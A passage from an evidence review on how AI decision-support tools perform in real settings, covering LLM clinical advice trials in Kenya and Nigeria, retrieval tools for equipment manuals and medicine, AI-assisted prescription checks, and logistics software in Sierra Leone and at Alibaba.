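Research staff also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. After the results came in, the physician rated the worker's two plans without being told which one was made with the model's advice. A software error initially always put the unassisted plan first, so the ratings cover only patients seen after the researchers fixed it.

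In response to the advice, workers revised the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. But the examining physicians found something wrong with the treatment in 64% of the unassisted plans, and the advice reduced that share by only 0.9 percentage points, with a rough interval from a 4-point reduction to a 2-point increase.

The revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a needed medicine (by 2.5 percentage points) or a care instruction (by 2.2 points), but they included more tests that the physicians considered useless. The physicians judged the original and revised plans equally harmful in about half of the pairs, and in the rest they preferred the revised plan only slightly more often.

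The blinding was imperfect. Physicians who guessed which plan was assisted were right 58% of the time, and they tended to favour the plan they believed was assisted. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results.

The laboratory tests give a measure that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the plans. After the advice, workers ordered fewer malaria tests that proved negative, which saved some effort in a season with little malaria. But they ordered more tests for urinary infection and anaemia that proved negative, and found hardly any more disease. Of the 49 patients with anaemia, workers ordered a test for four before the advice and five after it. The physicians ordered one for only four, so agreement with a physician is not always a sign of good care.

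In one case, the model's advice was to start malaria treatment only after a positive test. The worker instead deleted the test from the plan and kept the drug. The patient did have malaria, which the test would have shown, so the drug was right.

### What readers of the notes saw

Three academic physicians in Kano with specialist training also rated the plans for 59 patients, using the written record. The researchers chose these patients because the examining physician had rated the first plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans, so these patients are not typical.

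| Change in share of plans, after advice | Academic physicians reading the notes | Examining physicians, same 59 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Any error in treatment | −16 points | −4 points |
| Risk of long-term harm | −8 points | −7 points |
| Judged less harmful than the other plan | +25 points | −7 points |

All three changes reported by the academic physicians were statistically significant, and none of those reported by the examining physicians were. But the two groups' estimates for long-term harm are nearly the same. With so few patients, the examining physicians' estimate may be too imprecise to establish a benefit that the academic physicians also saw. The two groups disagree most clearly about which plan was less harmful.

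A review of the cases suggests that much of it concerned high blood pressure. The researchers had instructed the model to give high blood pressure a low priority unless the patient had signs of a severe heart condition. Yet in an example they published, the model's advice to the worker begins with rechecking a reading of 163/107, although the patient's problem was a painful joint.

A plan that ignores a high blood pressure reading looks deficient to someone reviewing the record. A physician who has talked to the patient may doubt that the patient will take tablets for years, or may think the joint problem is more urgent. The academic physicians could still be right, because they had more training and untreated high blood pressure causes strokes. The examining physicians knew more about the patient but may have misjudged the long-term risks.

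The two groups also had different evidence about omissions. Someone reading a note can judge whether the plan fits the recorded symptoms. But if the worker never asked about a symptom, the note and the plan may be consistent and both wrong. The academic physicians could read the examining physician's notes and the test results, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the 2025 Penda study, the raters had only the treating clinician's record, so they could not tell what that clinician had failed to notice.

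The Nigerian results give reason to expect that reviews of records will sometimes find a larger benefit than an examination of the patient would. They do not show that the improvement at Penda was an illusion, because the clinics, workers and instructions to the model were all different.

### Two ways for a person to filter badly

The model in Nigeria recommended 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the examining physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the direction of the rest was unclear. Workers followed 34% of the recommendations, and they were barely more likely to follow the helpful ones than the others.

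| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | What counted as good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penda, first version | 22% | 58% | It addressed a risk in the clinician's plan |
| Nigeria | 37% | 34% | It brought the plan closer to the physician's |

The Nigerian percentages may understate how good the workers' judgement was. Another language model, GPT-5, did the sorting, using one physician's plan as the standard. It could therefore count a sensible suggestion as bad because the physician had chosen a different treatment that would also work. The workers were also not responsible for treating these patients, so they may have thought less carefully about the advice than in ordinary practice.

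Rejecting sound advice was the larger problem at Penda, because most of the advice was sound. With the first version, clinicians ignored helpful advice in 362 consultations and avoided harmful advice in 48. If those counts are right, their filtering was worthwhile only if the harmful advice would have done, on average, at least 7.5 times as much harm as the helpful advice would have done good. Getting clinicians to accept more of the advice, as Penda tried to do with its coaching, could help.

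In Nigeria, accepting unsound advice mattered almost as much. For every 100 patients, workers made 74 changes that brought the plan closer to the physician's and 44 that moved it further away, a net gain of 30. Accepting all of the model's advice would have raised the good changes to 198 and the net gain to 66, but it would also have tripled the bad changes to 132. Telling these workers to trust the model more would have added roughly two bad changes for every three good ones.

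Workers were better at telling good advice from bad when it concerned non-drug care than when it concerned laboratory tests. For non-drug advice, such as what to tell the patient or when to refer, they followed 34% of the good recommendations and 11% of the bad. For laboratory tests the figures were 48% and 45%, and more of the test recommendations were bad than good. It may be easier to judge whether a patient needs to drink more fluids than whether a urine test is worthwhile. A tool that advised on home care and referral but not on tests would have spared these workers the kind of advice they were worst at judging.

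Poor notes explain only part of the bad advice. Abaluck and colleagues reran the model on the workers' original plans, but replaced the workers' record of the patient's symptoms and signs with the physician's. The recommendations on tests improved, but those on prescriptions barely changed. The model still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's plan.

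### Satisfied users

Clinicians liked these tools regardless of the measured benefit. In the 2025 Penda study, all 36 clinicians who had the tool and answered a survey said it improved their care, and 75% said the improvement was substantial, but more than a third of those with access did not answer. In Nigeria, workers reported that the model helped them provide better care in 95% of consultations, although the examining physicians saw almost no improvement.

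The Nigerian workers reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of consultations, but in a survey at the end of their time in the study, 56% of them agreed that its advice had contained errors. One possible reason for the low reporting rate is that workers had to write an explanation each time they reported an error.

Satisfaction can also come from a few memorable successes. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. After a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, she listened to his chest and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She finds about half of the tool's recommendations helpful and says the rest are seldom wrong. One case like the boy's may matter more than many improved notes, but a trial of 10,000 patients will contain too few such cases to affect the overall result.

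Among the 826 patients in the trial who answered a survey on the day of their visit, the median score was 4 out of 5 in both groups. Patients never saw the software, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without it.

### Older models and newer trials

All three Penda studies used GPT-4o, and the Nigerian consultations took place in the first half of 2025. The much stronger models now available would probably give fewer bad recommendations, so Agweyu and colleagues treat their trial as a benchmark for its time. But a better model can't make a clinician act on a red alert, and it can't use a symptom that nobody has written down. Penda also had to consider speed, and chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because late advice was of little use during a visit.

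Reviews of the wider field also find limited evidence on how these tools affect patients. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* found 11 studies of tools in use, five of which reported patient outcomes. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) still describes the effects on patients as uncertain.

In some newer studies, the model talks to the patient instead of commenting on the clinician's notes. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of one such approach. In October 2026, *The Lancet* published a study of AMIE, Google's medical AI, in a primary care clinic. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop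 one under the safety criteria set in advance, though they corrected or added to up to six.

A chatbot that questions patients could fill some of the gaps in the record that limited the advice in Nigeria. The AMIE study can't establish whether it does, because it had no comparison group and took place at a single hospital. For the same reasons, it can't establish the claim in the title of Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). A physician watched every conversation, so the study also doesn't show how safe the chatbot would be with less supervision.

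## Retrieval tools for clinicians and technicians

AI Consult, the tool in the Kenyan trials, gave its language model the same summary of national guidelines at every visit. One fixed summary can cover common complaints in a clinic, but not the contents of a hundred equipment manuals. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) runs a new search for each question. The model can then use documents that weren't in its training data, such as a company's private manuals, and the user can check the answer against its source.

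### From a question to an answer

Suppose an engineer on a ship types, "Compressor 2 has stopped and shows E17. What should I check?" The error code is invented, but most of the steps below match a system that Rossi, Mariani and colleagues built for the shipbuilder Fincantieri and describe in *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026). The ship equipment they studied has more than 100 manuals, each with hundreds of procedures.

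Software splits the manuals into passages before anyone asks a question. Rossi and colleagues tried passages of 400, 800 and 1,000 characters, or roughly 70 to 170 words. A short passage is easier to match to a precise question, but splitting may separate an instruction from the warning above it.

The software then indexes the passages by meaning, by exact words, or both. To index by meaning, it uses a model to convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. An exact-word index records which words and codes each passage contains and gives rare ones more weight.

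When the question arrives, the software converts it into an embedding too and compares it with those of the passages, often by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of the passage. The closer the result is to 1, the closer the question and passage are in meaning. This search can match "has stopped" with "unexpected shutdown", but it may barely distinguish E17 from E71 if the manual describes both codes in similar sentences. A search for exact words finds E17 easily but misses "unexpected shutdown" when the question contains "has stopped" instead.

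Combined search adds the two scores together. Damarla and Zhu (2026), in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, used these weights:

combined score = 0.1 × keyword score + 0.9 × meaning score

Suppose the correct passage, on E17, scores 0.80 for meaning and 0.60 for keywords, while the passage on E71 scores 0.82 and 0.20. Searching by meaning alone would put the E71 passage first. The combined scores are 0.78 for E17 and 0.76 for E71, so using both puts the correct passage first.

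The software selects the highest-scoring passages, four in Rossi and colleagues' system, and sends them to the language model with the question. Selecting more passages is more likely to include the right one, but also adds irrelevant text. The model then writes an answer, such as "Check the oil level, then reset the pressure switch", and the engineer sees the sources next to it. In some systems the software lists the passages it selected, while in others the model writes the citations, so it can cite a passage that does not support the answer or a document that does not exist.

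### Where the answer can go wrong

| Failure | What the engineer receives | How the engineer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated manual | An old procedure, quoted correctly | The cited manual is older than the latest revision |
| Wrong equipment variant | The meaning of E17 on another compressor | The model number on the cited page differs from the one on the machine |
| Passage cut in two | The repair steps without the warning to release the pressure first | The full page contains the warning |
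| Right passage misread | The right steps in the wrong order | The cited passage gives a different order |
| No passage found | General advice about compressors | The answer has no source, or none of its sources mentions E17 |

If a retrieval tool answers from a manual that is outdated or written for a different variant of the machine, the answer will agree with the manual, so comparing the two won't reveal the error. The engineer has to compare the manual with the machine.

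Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, measured how often search and citation fail. Eighteen medical experts examined the 16 passages that a typical system retrieved for each of 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of a US licensing exam. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. On average, the passages for a question contained 41% of the facts that a good answer needed.

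The two language models in the study then cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. When someone asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and the smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, used them in its answer. GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study as support. A reader would have to open that study to discover that it had used the dose but had not examined its safety.

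Retrieval can also make a model leave out necessary facts. When the search missed the evidence for such a fact, Llama-3.1-8B included the fact 39% of the time, compared with 47% when it answered the same questions without retrieval. Checking citations does not reveal an omission, because the answer contains no statement to check.

### Question tests without users

Most tests of these tools measure only how accurately the software answers. On 2,374 medical exam questions, Kim and colleagues found that ordinary retrieval lowered the accuracy of six of nine models. The accuracy of GPT-5.4, one of the strongest, fell by 2.6 percentage points (interval 1.3 to 3.9). The researchers then had the models reason about each question before searching and filtered out irrelevant passages. With these changes, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.6 points higher than without retrieval, but the two strongest models still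 gained nothing.

Strong models have probably already learned most textbook medicine, so retrieved passages add little and sometimes mislead. The result is weak evidence about how useful retrieval is for a hospital's own protocols or a guideline revised last month, which a model can't have learned in training.

Damarla and Zhu tested search methods on 534 multiple-choice questions about industrial faults, such as which sensor would reveal a winding fault in an electric motor. The software compared each option with 2,133 past questions whose answers it had and chose the option with the best support. It did not use a language model to write an answer.

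Combined search answered 73.4% of the questions correctly, only 13 questions more than searching by meaning (71.0%). Two keyword methods scored 59.2% and 56.2%. When the researchers reworded the questions, shuffled the options and added plausible wrong ones, combined search fell to between 27% and 29%. Random guessing would score about 28% on the original questions and less on those with extra options. Both keyword methods scored about 34% on the harder of the two altered sets, better than combined search, so the advantage of combined search may depend on questions being phrased like those in the collection.

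A language model that Damarla and Zhu trained on the past questions scored 88.0% on the original test and 41–43% on the altered ones, better than any search method. No engineers or technicians took part. The test also doesn't measure how well the same methods would find a procedure in a manual, because the collection consisted of questions and answers.

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the reading step on its own by giving models the alarm conditions directly, for example a temperature above 80°F, and asking which maintenance action fitted. The best of 29 models scored 73.6%, while nine practitioners averaged 45.0% on a sample of the questions. But when the researchers inverted the conditions so that the original answer became wrong, the leading model still chose that answer 63% of the time. A model that recognises a familiar pattern instead of reading the conditions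 could misread a passage even when the search has found the right one. Removing the description of the equipment reduced the accuracy of three models by 8.6% to 10.2%, which suggests that technicians should state exactly which machine they are asking about.

### Manuals for ships and hospital equipment

Rossi and colleagues came closer to real work by using actual manuals. They chose 25 faults and asked about each in four ways, varying whether the question used the manual's terms or more generic ones and whether it named the relevant document. The four retrieved passages included the right one 41% of the time when questions used the manual's terms and 19% of the time when they used generic terms.

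The researchers then read the answers of the most accurate of three language models:

| Question | All steps | Some steps | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual's terms, document named | 64% | 28% | 8% |
| Generic terms, document named | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| Manual's terms, no document named | 44% | 20% | 36% |
| Generic terms, no document named | 24% | 20% | 56% |

Some of the answers that included all the steps also added extra ones. The results are better than one would expect from the search figures alone, perhaps because the model could adapt a similar procedure when the search missed the right one. This is useful for machines that really are alike but dangerous for others. An engineer may also need two procedures for the same symptom. In one of Fincantieri's manuals, missing vibration readings from a pump can mean either a damaged cable or a faulty sensor.

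When the researchers read the answers themselves, they found that the share of wrong ones rose from 8% to 56% when the question was vague. An automatic check missed much of this increase. Three other language models scored the answers for similarity to the manual, and their scores did not fall much for vague questions.

Retrieval clearly helped here, unlike in the medical exams. When the researchers emptied the document collection, 60% of answers to the best-worded questions were wrong, compared with 8% when the manuals were available. The language models were small because the company wanted to keep its manuals on its own computers, and stronger ones would probably read the passages better. None of Fincantieri's operators took part, so the study does not show whether the tool speeds up repairs, whether operators would notice its wrong answers, or whether they would find the procedure faster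 than with an ordinary search.

Hospital technicians in many poorer countries have no manual to search. *Empowering Medical Equipment Sustainability in Low-Resource Settings* (Atabonfack, Issah and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Ugandan hospitals and research institutions in which 34% of medical devices were faulty and 85.6% lacked operating manuals. The paper's prototype uses 15 technical documents to answer questions about one ultrasound machine. It keeps error codes in a separate index so that a search for a code does not return general text from the user manual.

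The prototype matched all 90 error codes in the test with the right description. The codes came from the same manuals as the index, so this result shows only that the lookup worked. The prototype also answered 24 of 30 other questions accurately and completely. The paper's summary describes this as 80% accuracy in suggesting corrective actions, but the questions were about operation, safety and handling. The developers ran both tests themselves, without technicians.

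Retrieval can also draw on records of past repairs. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for analysts who monitor machines in process industries such as papermaking. Analysts consider fewer than 20% of the alarms from existing systems informative. For a new alarm, the system can find similar past sensor signals, along with the notes and work orders analysts wrote at the time. This could help an analyst dismiss an alarm caused by a loose cable, but the results are preliminary, and the researchers evaluated them with the help of one experienced analyst.

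### Doctors' ratings of answers

OpenEvidence, a retrieval tool for doctors, answers clinical questions from medical literature and cites its sources. According to the review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, the company reports that more than 40% of US physicians consult it daily.

The largest comparison is *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), in which 149 physicians rated answers to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. The answers came from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and the physicians saw them two at a time without knowing which tool had written each one. The share of comparisons that OpenEvidence won exceeded the share it lost by 25 percentage points for accuracy and 39 points for quality of sources.

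The questions were real, and specialists judged answers in their own field. But OpenEvidence supplied the questions and sent out the surveys, and its lead was smaller among physicians who did not have an account with it. On questions from an independent collection, its lead in accuracy fell to 14 points. In the main analysis, physicians could not see the citations, although they were rating sources and ease of checking. They typically spent about two minutes on each comparison, so they could easily have missed a well-written error.

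Another blinded comparison had the opposite result. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, raters preferred ChatGPT-5 Thinking, a general-purpose model, to OpenEvidence and another specialised medical tool. The two studies used different models and questions, so neither ranking is likely to hold everywhere. They also compared whole products, which differ in much more than retrieval, and they don't show whether doctors make better decisions with the higher-rated answers.

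A randomised trial with 41 internal medicine physicians compares how OpenEvidence and GPT-4 influence diagnosis and treatment decisions. Tundra Space's *Comparing OpenEvidence and GPT-4 for Diagnostic Reasoning and Management Decisions* gives the trial's completion date as December 2025. Studies in real care remain scarce in nursing too. The review *Applications, Technical Characteristics, and Evaluation Approaches of Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Nursing* found only four in clinical or service settings.

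### Pharmacists checking prescriptions

Two experiments tested such tools with pharmacists. The better known, reported in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025), had six pharmacists in Singapore look for 91 prescribing errors in 40 fictional cases based on real ones. Each pharmacist reviewed some cases alone and others with a language model's comments. They identified 61% of the errors with the tool and 46% without it. With the tool, they found 66% of the errors that could cause serious harm, about 1.5 times the share they found alone.

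The pharmacists in the study used a model without retrieval, which makes the study weaker evidence for retrieval tools. The researchers first tested five models with and without access to hospital drug guidelines. Retrieval improved four of them, but the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 51% without it and 49% with it, so they chose the version without. In an earlier version of the study, *Development and Testing of a Novel Large Language Model-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2024), the pharmacists scored 54.1% with a retrieval tool, and the tool alone scored 31.1%.

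The 2025 study included so few pharmacists that chance could explain the differences in results between pharmacists alone, the tool alone and the two together (P = 0.38). The tool also seemed to make pharmacists worse at spotting wrong doses. They caught 43% with it and 52% without it. Ong and colleagues note that the model was not trained only on carefully checked or current dosing guidance. A hospital's own dosing guide could supply such guidance if the search found the right entry and the model used it.

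A newer experiment did include a form of retrieval. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, had two junior pharmacists check 213 real prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital. The software looked up each drug by its code, rather than searching by meaning, and gave the model the official package insert. If a code had no match, the software flagged the drug for manual review, so the pharmacist would know the model had no source for it.

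The researchers also ran the same model without the inserts, so they could measure what the lookup contributed. The model made false statements about 42 prescriptions without the inserts and 10 with them.

| | Pharmacist alone | Tool alone | Pharmacist with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty prescriptions found | 34 of 62 | 62 of 62 | 61 of 62 |
| Sound prescriptions wrongly flagged | 9 of 151 | 15 of 151 | 5 of 151 |
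| Prescriptions judged correctly | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.2% |

Pharmacists using the tool did better than either pharmacists or the tool alone, which is unusual in experiments of this kind. They filtered its alerts well, dismissing 10 of 15 false alarms and only one of 62 correct alerts. Leaving aside the pharmacists' time, this filtering was worthwhile unless missing a faulty prescription is more than ten times as bad as wrongly questioning a sound one. Average review time fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes, not counting the 15 to 30 seconds the tool took to process each prescription beforehand.

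The task suited the tool because most of the errors were drugs that did not fit the recorded diagnosis, which a reader can usually check in the package insert. The sample also contained no dangerous drug interactions, and eight of the model's ten remaining false statements were about interactions. Experienced pharmacists would probably miss fewer errors on their own and so gain less from the tool.

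Faulty prescriptions were also common in the sample, at 29%. Liu and colleagues estimate that if only 5% were faulty, the share of correct alerts would fall from about 80% to 35%, and pharmacists might start to dismiss more alerts. The pharmacists reviewed these prescriptions after the hospital had issued them, so the study could not measure any effect on patients.

### Claims about faster repairs

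Vendors make claims about job length and rework, which the studies of manuals did not measure. The consultancy BCG, which sells an AI product for field service, describes a renewable energy company whose technicians used the product to look up service histories and troubleshoot faults. BCG reports that jobs became 15–20% shorter and that rework on troubleshooting jobs improved by 10–20%, but it gives no comparison group or number of technicians and doesn't explain how the company measured rework.

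Workers at a European rail operator wore glasses that displayed procedures and connected them to remote experts by video. BCG reports that experienced workers became 20% more efficient within a month and newer ones nearly 30%, but the gain may have come from the experts rather than the retrieved text. BCG also mentions projected savings of $200 million over five years if the operator extends the glasses to repair and refurbishment work.

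Such gains are plausible, since a technician who finds the right page sooner can start the repair sooner. But average job time also falls when a company gets more easy faults, keeps more spare parts in its vans, or has technicians who stop too early. If the company logs the return visits as new jobs, its records will show shorter jobs and no extra rework.

The studies by Rossi, Atabonfack and Löwenmark and their colleagues cannot confirm BCG's figures, because none compared technicians with and without a retrieval tool. Atabonfack and colleagues plan a pilot in East African hospitals that will record time to diagnosis and how long equipment stays in working order. If they randomly chose which hospitals received the tool first, the pilot could also show how much of any improvement came from the tool.

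## Field experiments and rollouts in logistics

Logistics offers better evidence than equipment repair, because a government or company can introduce planning software in some places, or for some orders, and compare them with the rest. Medicine distribution in Sierra Leone is a safety-critical example, since a clinic without the right drug may be unable to stop a mother's bleeding after birth. Mistakes with parcels, car parts and vending machines mostly cost money, but experiments in those settings provide more direct evidence about overrides.

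### Dividing a country's medicines

Sierra Leone offers free medicines to pregnant women and children under five. Donors provide much of the stock, and the National Medical Supplies Agency distributes it once a quarter. Even when the country has enough of a medicine, some clinics run out while others have a surplus. Officials used to divide the stock with a complicated Excel spreadsheet, and district managers often changed its figures because they thought the spreadsheet did not reflect what clinics needed.

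Chung, Bayoh and colleagues worked with the government to build a replacement. They describe it in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines in Sierra Leone via Machine Learning*, a preprint of a study that *Nature* published in 2026.

The software first forecasts how much of each product each clinic will need. On average it has 28 reliable records per product at each clinic, too few for a separate forecast, so it learns from all the clinics together. For example, if demand for a medicine follows the seasons at clinics with good records, the software can apply the same pattern to the others. Poorer areas tend to have the worst records, so the software relies more there on an estimate of how many women and children live within reach of the clinic.

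The records also show what patients received, which may be less than they needed. A clinic that ran out after handing out 60 packs might have needed 100. Chung and colleagues therefore left out periods with shortages when they trained the model.

In the second step, the software divides the national stock of each product among the clinics. It considers many possible levels of demand and looks for the division with the smallest average unmet demand, adding up for all clinics:

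unmet demand = demand − stock on hand − new delivery (or zero if the clinic has enough)

Suppose two clinics have no stock and must share 100 packs. Clinic A will certainly need 50, and clinic B is equally likely to need 30 or 70. Sending 50 to each leaves an average shortage of 10 packs. Sending 60 to B, to guard against the worse case, leaves an average shortage of 15, because A would be 10 short and B would still be 5 short on average. The software would choose the equal split. The researchers also gave more weight in training to clinics that were likely to run short, because a forecasting error does little harm at a clinic with plenty of stock.

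Managers at the agency and in the districts then reviewed the proposed quantities, and district managers could override them. According to Penn Today's *Transforming health care logistics with low cost AI*, local officials feared the software might replace them or leave them to take the blame if something went wrong. Angel Chung, the study's first author, spent weeks training them, and the new application closely resembled their old spreadsheet.

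Local knowledge also influenced the design. In *Behind the Paper*, one of the researchers recalls learning on field visits that small clinics were often closed, which forced patients to travel to larger ones in an emergency. Managers have less reason to override the software when it takes more of this knowledge into account.

### The first five districts

In the second quarter of 2023, the government introduced the software in 5 randomly selected districts of the country's 16. It had already fixed the quantities for the other 11, so any gains in the five could not come from stock taken from the others. The researchers compared 312 clinics in the five districts with 746 in the others. The data page for the published study, *Data from: Improving access to essential medicines via decision-aware machine learning* (2026), reports an estimated 19% rise in consumption of the allocated products.

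This estimate comes from synthetic difference-in-differences. Ordinary difference-in-differences assumes that both groups would have changed at the same pace without the software. The synthetic version makes that more plausible by weighting the comparison clinics so that their combined earlier consumption follows a similar trend to that of the clinics with the software. It also gives more weight to the earlier quarters that most resemble the later period.

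Weighting cannot correct for other changes that happened only in the five districts at the same time, and the researchers had only three earlier quarters to match on. The result may also look more precise than it is, because the government randomised whole districts rather than individual clinics.

Other analyses also found that consumption increased. Ordinary difference-in-differences gave an increase of 21%. Comparing the allocated products with 25 others that the software did not handle gave a larger increase, which Chung and colleagues report as 48% in the main text of the preprint but 40% in the supplement. It is therefore fairly likely that consumption rose, but less clear by how much.

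To count gloves and tablets on the same scale, the researchers subtracted each product's average consumption and divided by its standard deviation. In the preprint, they calculated the percentage increase on that scale, so 19% does not literally mean 19% more tablets, but a rough conversion gives a similar answer. The ordinary method's estimate was 0.124 standard deviations, which for a typical clinic would be about 16% of average monthly consumption of folic acid and 19% for zinc.

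### Why consumption stands in for access

The aim was to reduce the number of patients who leave without their medicine, but clinics do not record them. Chung and colleagues therefore relied on a simple identity:

demand = consumption + unmet demand

If the software does not change how many people need a medicine, each extra pack that patients receive reduces unmet demand by one pack. Consumption is therefore a more direct measure of patients' welfare than forecast accuracy or warehouse stock.

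The assumption could fail if staff at a well-stocked clinic prescribe more freely, since some of the extra medicine would then go to people who do not need it. Patients may also not take the medicine they receive. The researchers did not estimate any effect on illness or deaths, so the study shows that access to medicine improved, but not that health did.

Chung and colleagues counted how often clinics ran out of a product. The count fell, but by an amount that chance could explain. They consider the count a poor target because software could reduce it by sending nothing to a few large clinics and keeping all the small ones well stocked.

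Clinics with a history of shortages seem to have gained most. Penn Today reports that consumption there rose 32%. These clinics tend to serve poorer and more remote areas, where a forecast based only on good records would have been least reliable.

### What the software replaced

Before the rollout, the researchers tested their method on past data, assuming that supplies were tight. It left 98% less unmet demand than the Excel spreadsheet, but only 27% less than a rule that divided the stock in proportion to population. These figures imply that the population rule alone would have removed about 97% of the spreadsheet's unmet demand.

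In the simulation, most of the improvement came from abandoning a bad spreadsheet. The field results can't show whether this was true in practice, because the comparison districts still used the spreadsheet, with their managers' corrections. A government with no such software might first try the population rule, which needs far less data.

The system costs $30 a month for a server and requires no additional staff. This excludes the cost of developing the software and training officials, but the running cost is very low for a tool that now covers an estimated two million women and children.

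### High compliance does not show that overrides are harmful

Chung and colleagues report compliance of 89% to 100% in the five districts. Compliance here is slightly different from adherence, because it measures how close the quantities clinics received were to those the software recommended. A district that changed every delivery a little could score the same as one that changed a few deliveries a lot.

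In the three districts with compliance above 95%, the estimated rise in consumption was 36%, nearly twice the overall figure. There are several reasons to doubt that managers in the other two districts lost much of the benefit by overriding the software.

Compliance was not randomly assigned, and the researchers attribute the lower figures mainly to logistical and communication problems. For example, the presidential election delayed deliveries in both of the less compliant districts. A late or incomplete delivery can reduce both compliance and consumption even if no manager disagreed with the software.

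The researchers calculated the 36% by using the random selection of districts to estimate the overall effect, then attributing all of it to the three districts with high compliance. If those districts had three fifths of the clinics, a 19% rise overall would become 19 / 0.6, or about 32%, there. This method is correct only if the software had no effect in the other two districts, where compliance was still 93% and 89%. Most of the difference between 19% and 36% could therefore come from that assumption. In a simpler regression in the preprint's supplement, high compliance is associated with slightly lower consumption.

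From the third quarter of 2023, the government used the software nationwide, and every district reported full compliance. Managers could still override its recommendations, but they apparently made no changes. The Sierra Leone results are therefore mainly evidence about good recommendations that are almost always followed. Researchers would need a setting where people override more often to learn whether the managers' review adds anything.

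### Packers who choose a larger box

In the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, software assigns items to boxes and sets the packing order to fill each box as fully as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, often by taking a larger box. On average, these departures slowed packing.

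The researchers distinguish two reasons why workers depart from an instruction. In an information-based override, the worker has information that the software lacks and has a better solution. For example, a packer may see that a toy's packaging bulges, although the database lists it as flat. In a complexity-based override, the instruction may be correct, but the worker cannot carry it out exactly or does not want to. For example, nine items may fit into a small box only if the packer turns each one the right way, so the packer uses a bigger box.

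Both overrides look the same in the company's records, but they call for different remedies. If the toy bulges, forcing the packer to use the small box would damage it, and someone should correct the database instead. If the packing plan is too fiddly, forcing the packer to follow it may save cardboard but waste time. A simpler plan may be better overall, even if it scores worse in the software.

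Sun and colleagues took the second approach. Their new algorithm predicts which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box and changes the instructions for those packages in advance. For two weeks in August and September 2018, the researchers randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. The experiment covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages.

For the packages the new algorithm targeted, workers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time, compared with 29.5% under the old algorithm. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%.

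Packing time is the more informative of the two measures. If the software recommends the larger box that a worker would have chosen anyway, the records show one less override even though the worker does the same thing as before. Workers also packed faster, which shows that the new instructions made the work easier, perhaps because workers no longer tried the small box first.

The saving applies only to the targeted packages. If they made up a tenth of all packages, overall packing time would fall by about 0.45%, which could still be valuable to a company that packs millions of boxes. Larger boxes cost more, and under the old algorithm workers switched to one for about three in ten of the targeted packages. If the new algorithm recommends larger boxes for many of the rest, the cost of the extra cardboard offsets some of the benefit of faster packing.

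### Managers who know some products better

At Alibaba, the researchers changed the software to suit the workers. A company can also change which decisions people may override. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied this at a car spare parts retailer where managers could override a data-driven tool's decisions.

Overall, the overrides significantly reduced profit. But when Kesavan and Kushwaha split the products by life-cycle stage, they found that managers did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature or declining ones.

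A likely explanation is that a growing product has a short sales history, which is a poor guide to future demand. A manager may have private information, such as knowing that a popular car model is reaching the age at which a certain part wears out. In theory, such information allows a person to improve on a more accurate tool. For a mature product, years of sales records already contain most of what the manager knows, so an override is more likely to add error.

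A made-up example shows why the average is a poor basis for a rule. Suppose managers make 70 overrides on mature products, losing $10 each time, and 30 on growing products, gaining $15 each time. They lose $250 in total. Forbidding all overrides would avoid that loss, but allowing them only for growing products would gain $450.

Such a rule depends on recognising the growth stage in time, which is easier in hindsight. It also may not apply to other kinds of stock. A newly introduced medicine has a short record too, so a pharmacist's knowledge might be unusually valuable. But the retailer's experiment measured profit, and a shortage of medicine does more harm than a lost sale.

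### Vending machines and the cost of following advice

Good advice may fail simply because following it takes more work. Kawaguchi (2019), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, tested an algorithm for a company that runs drinks vending machines in the Tokyo area. Each week the algorithm chose which drinks every machine should stock, then used the sales figures to improve its next choice.

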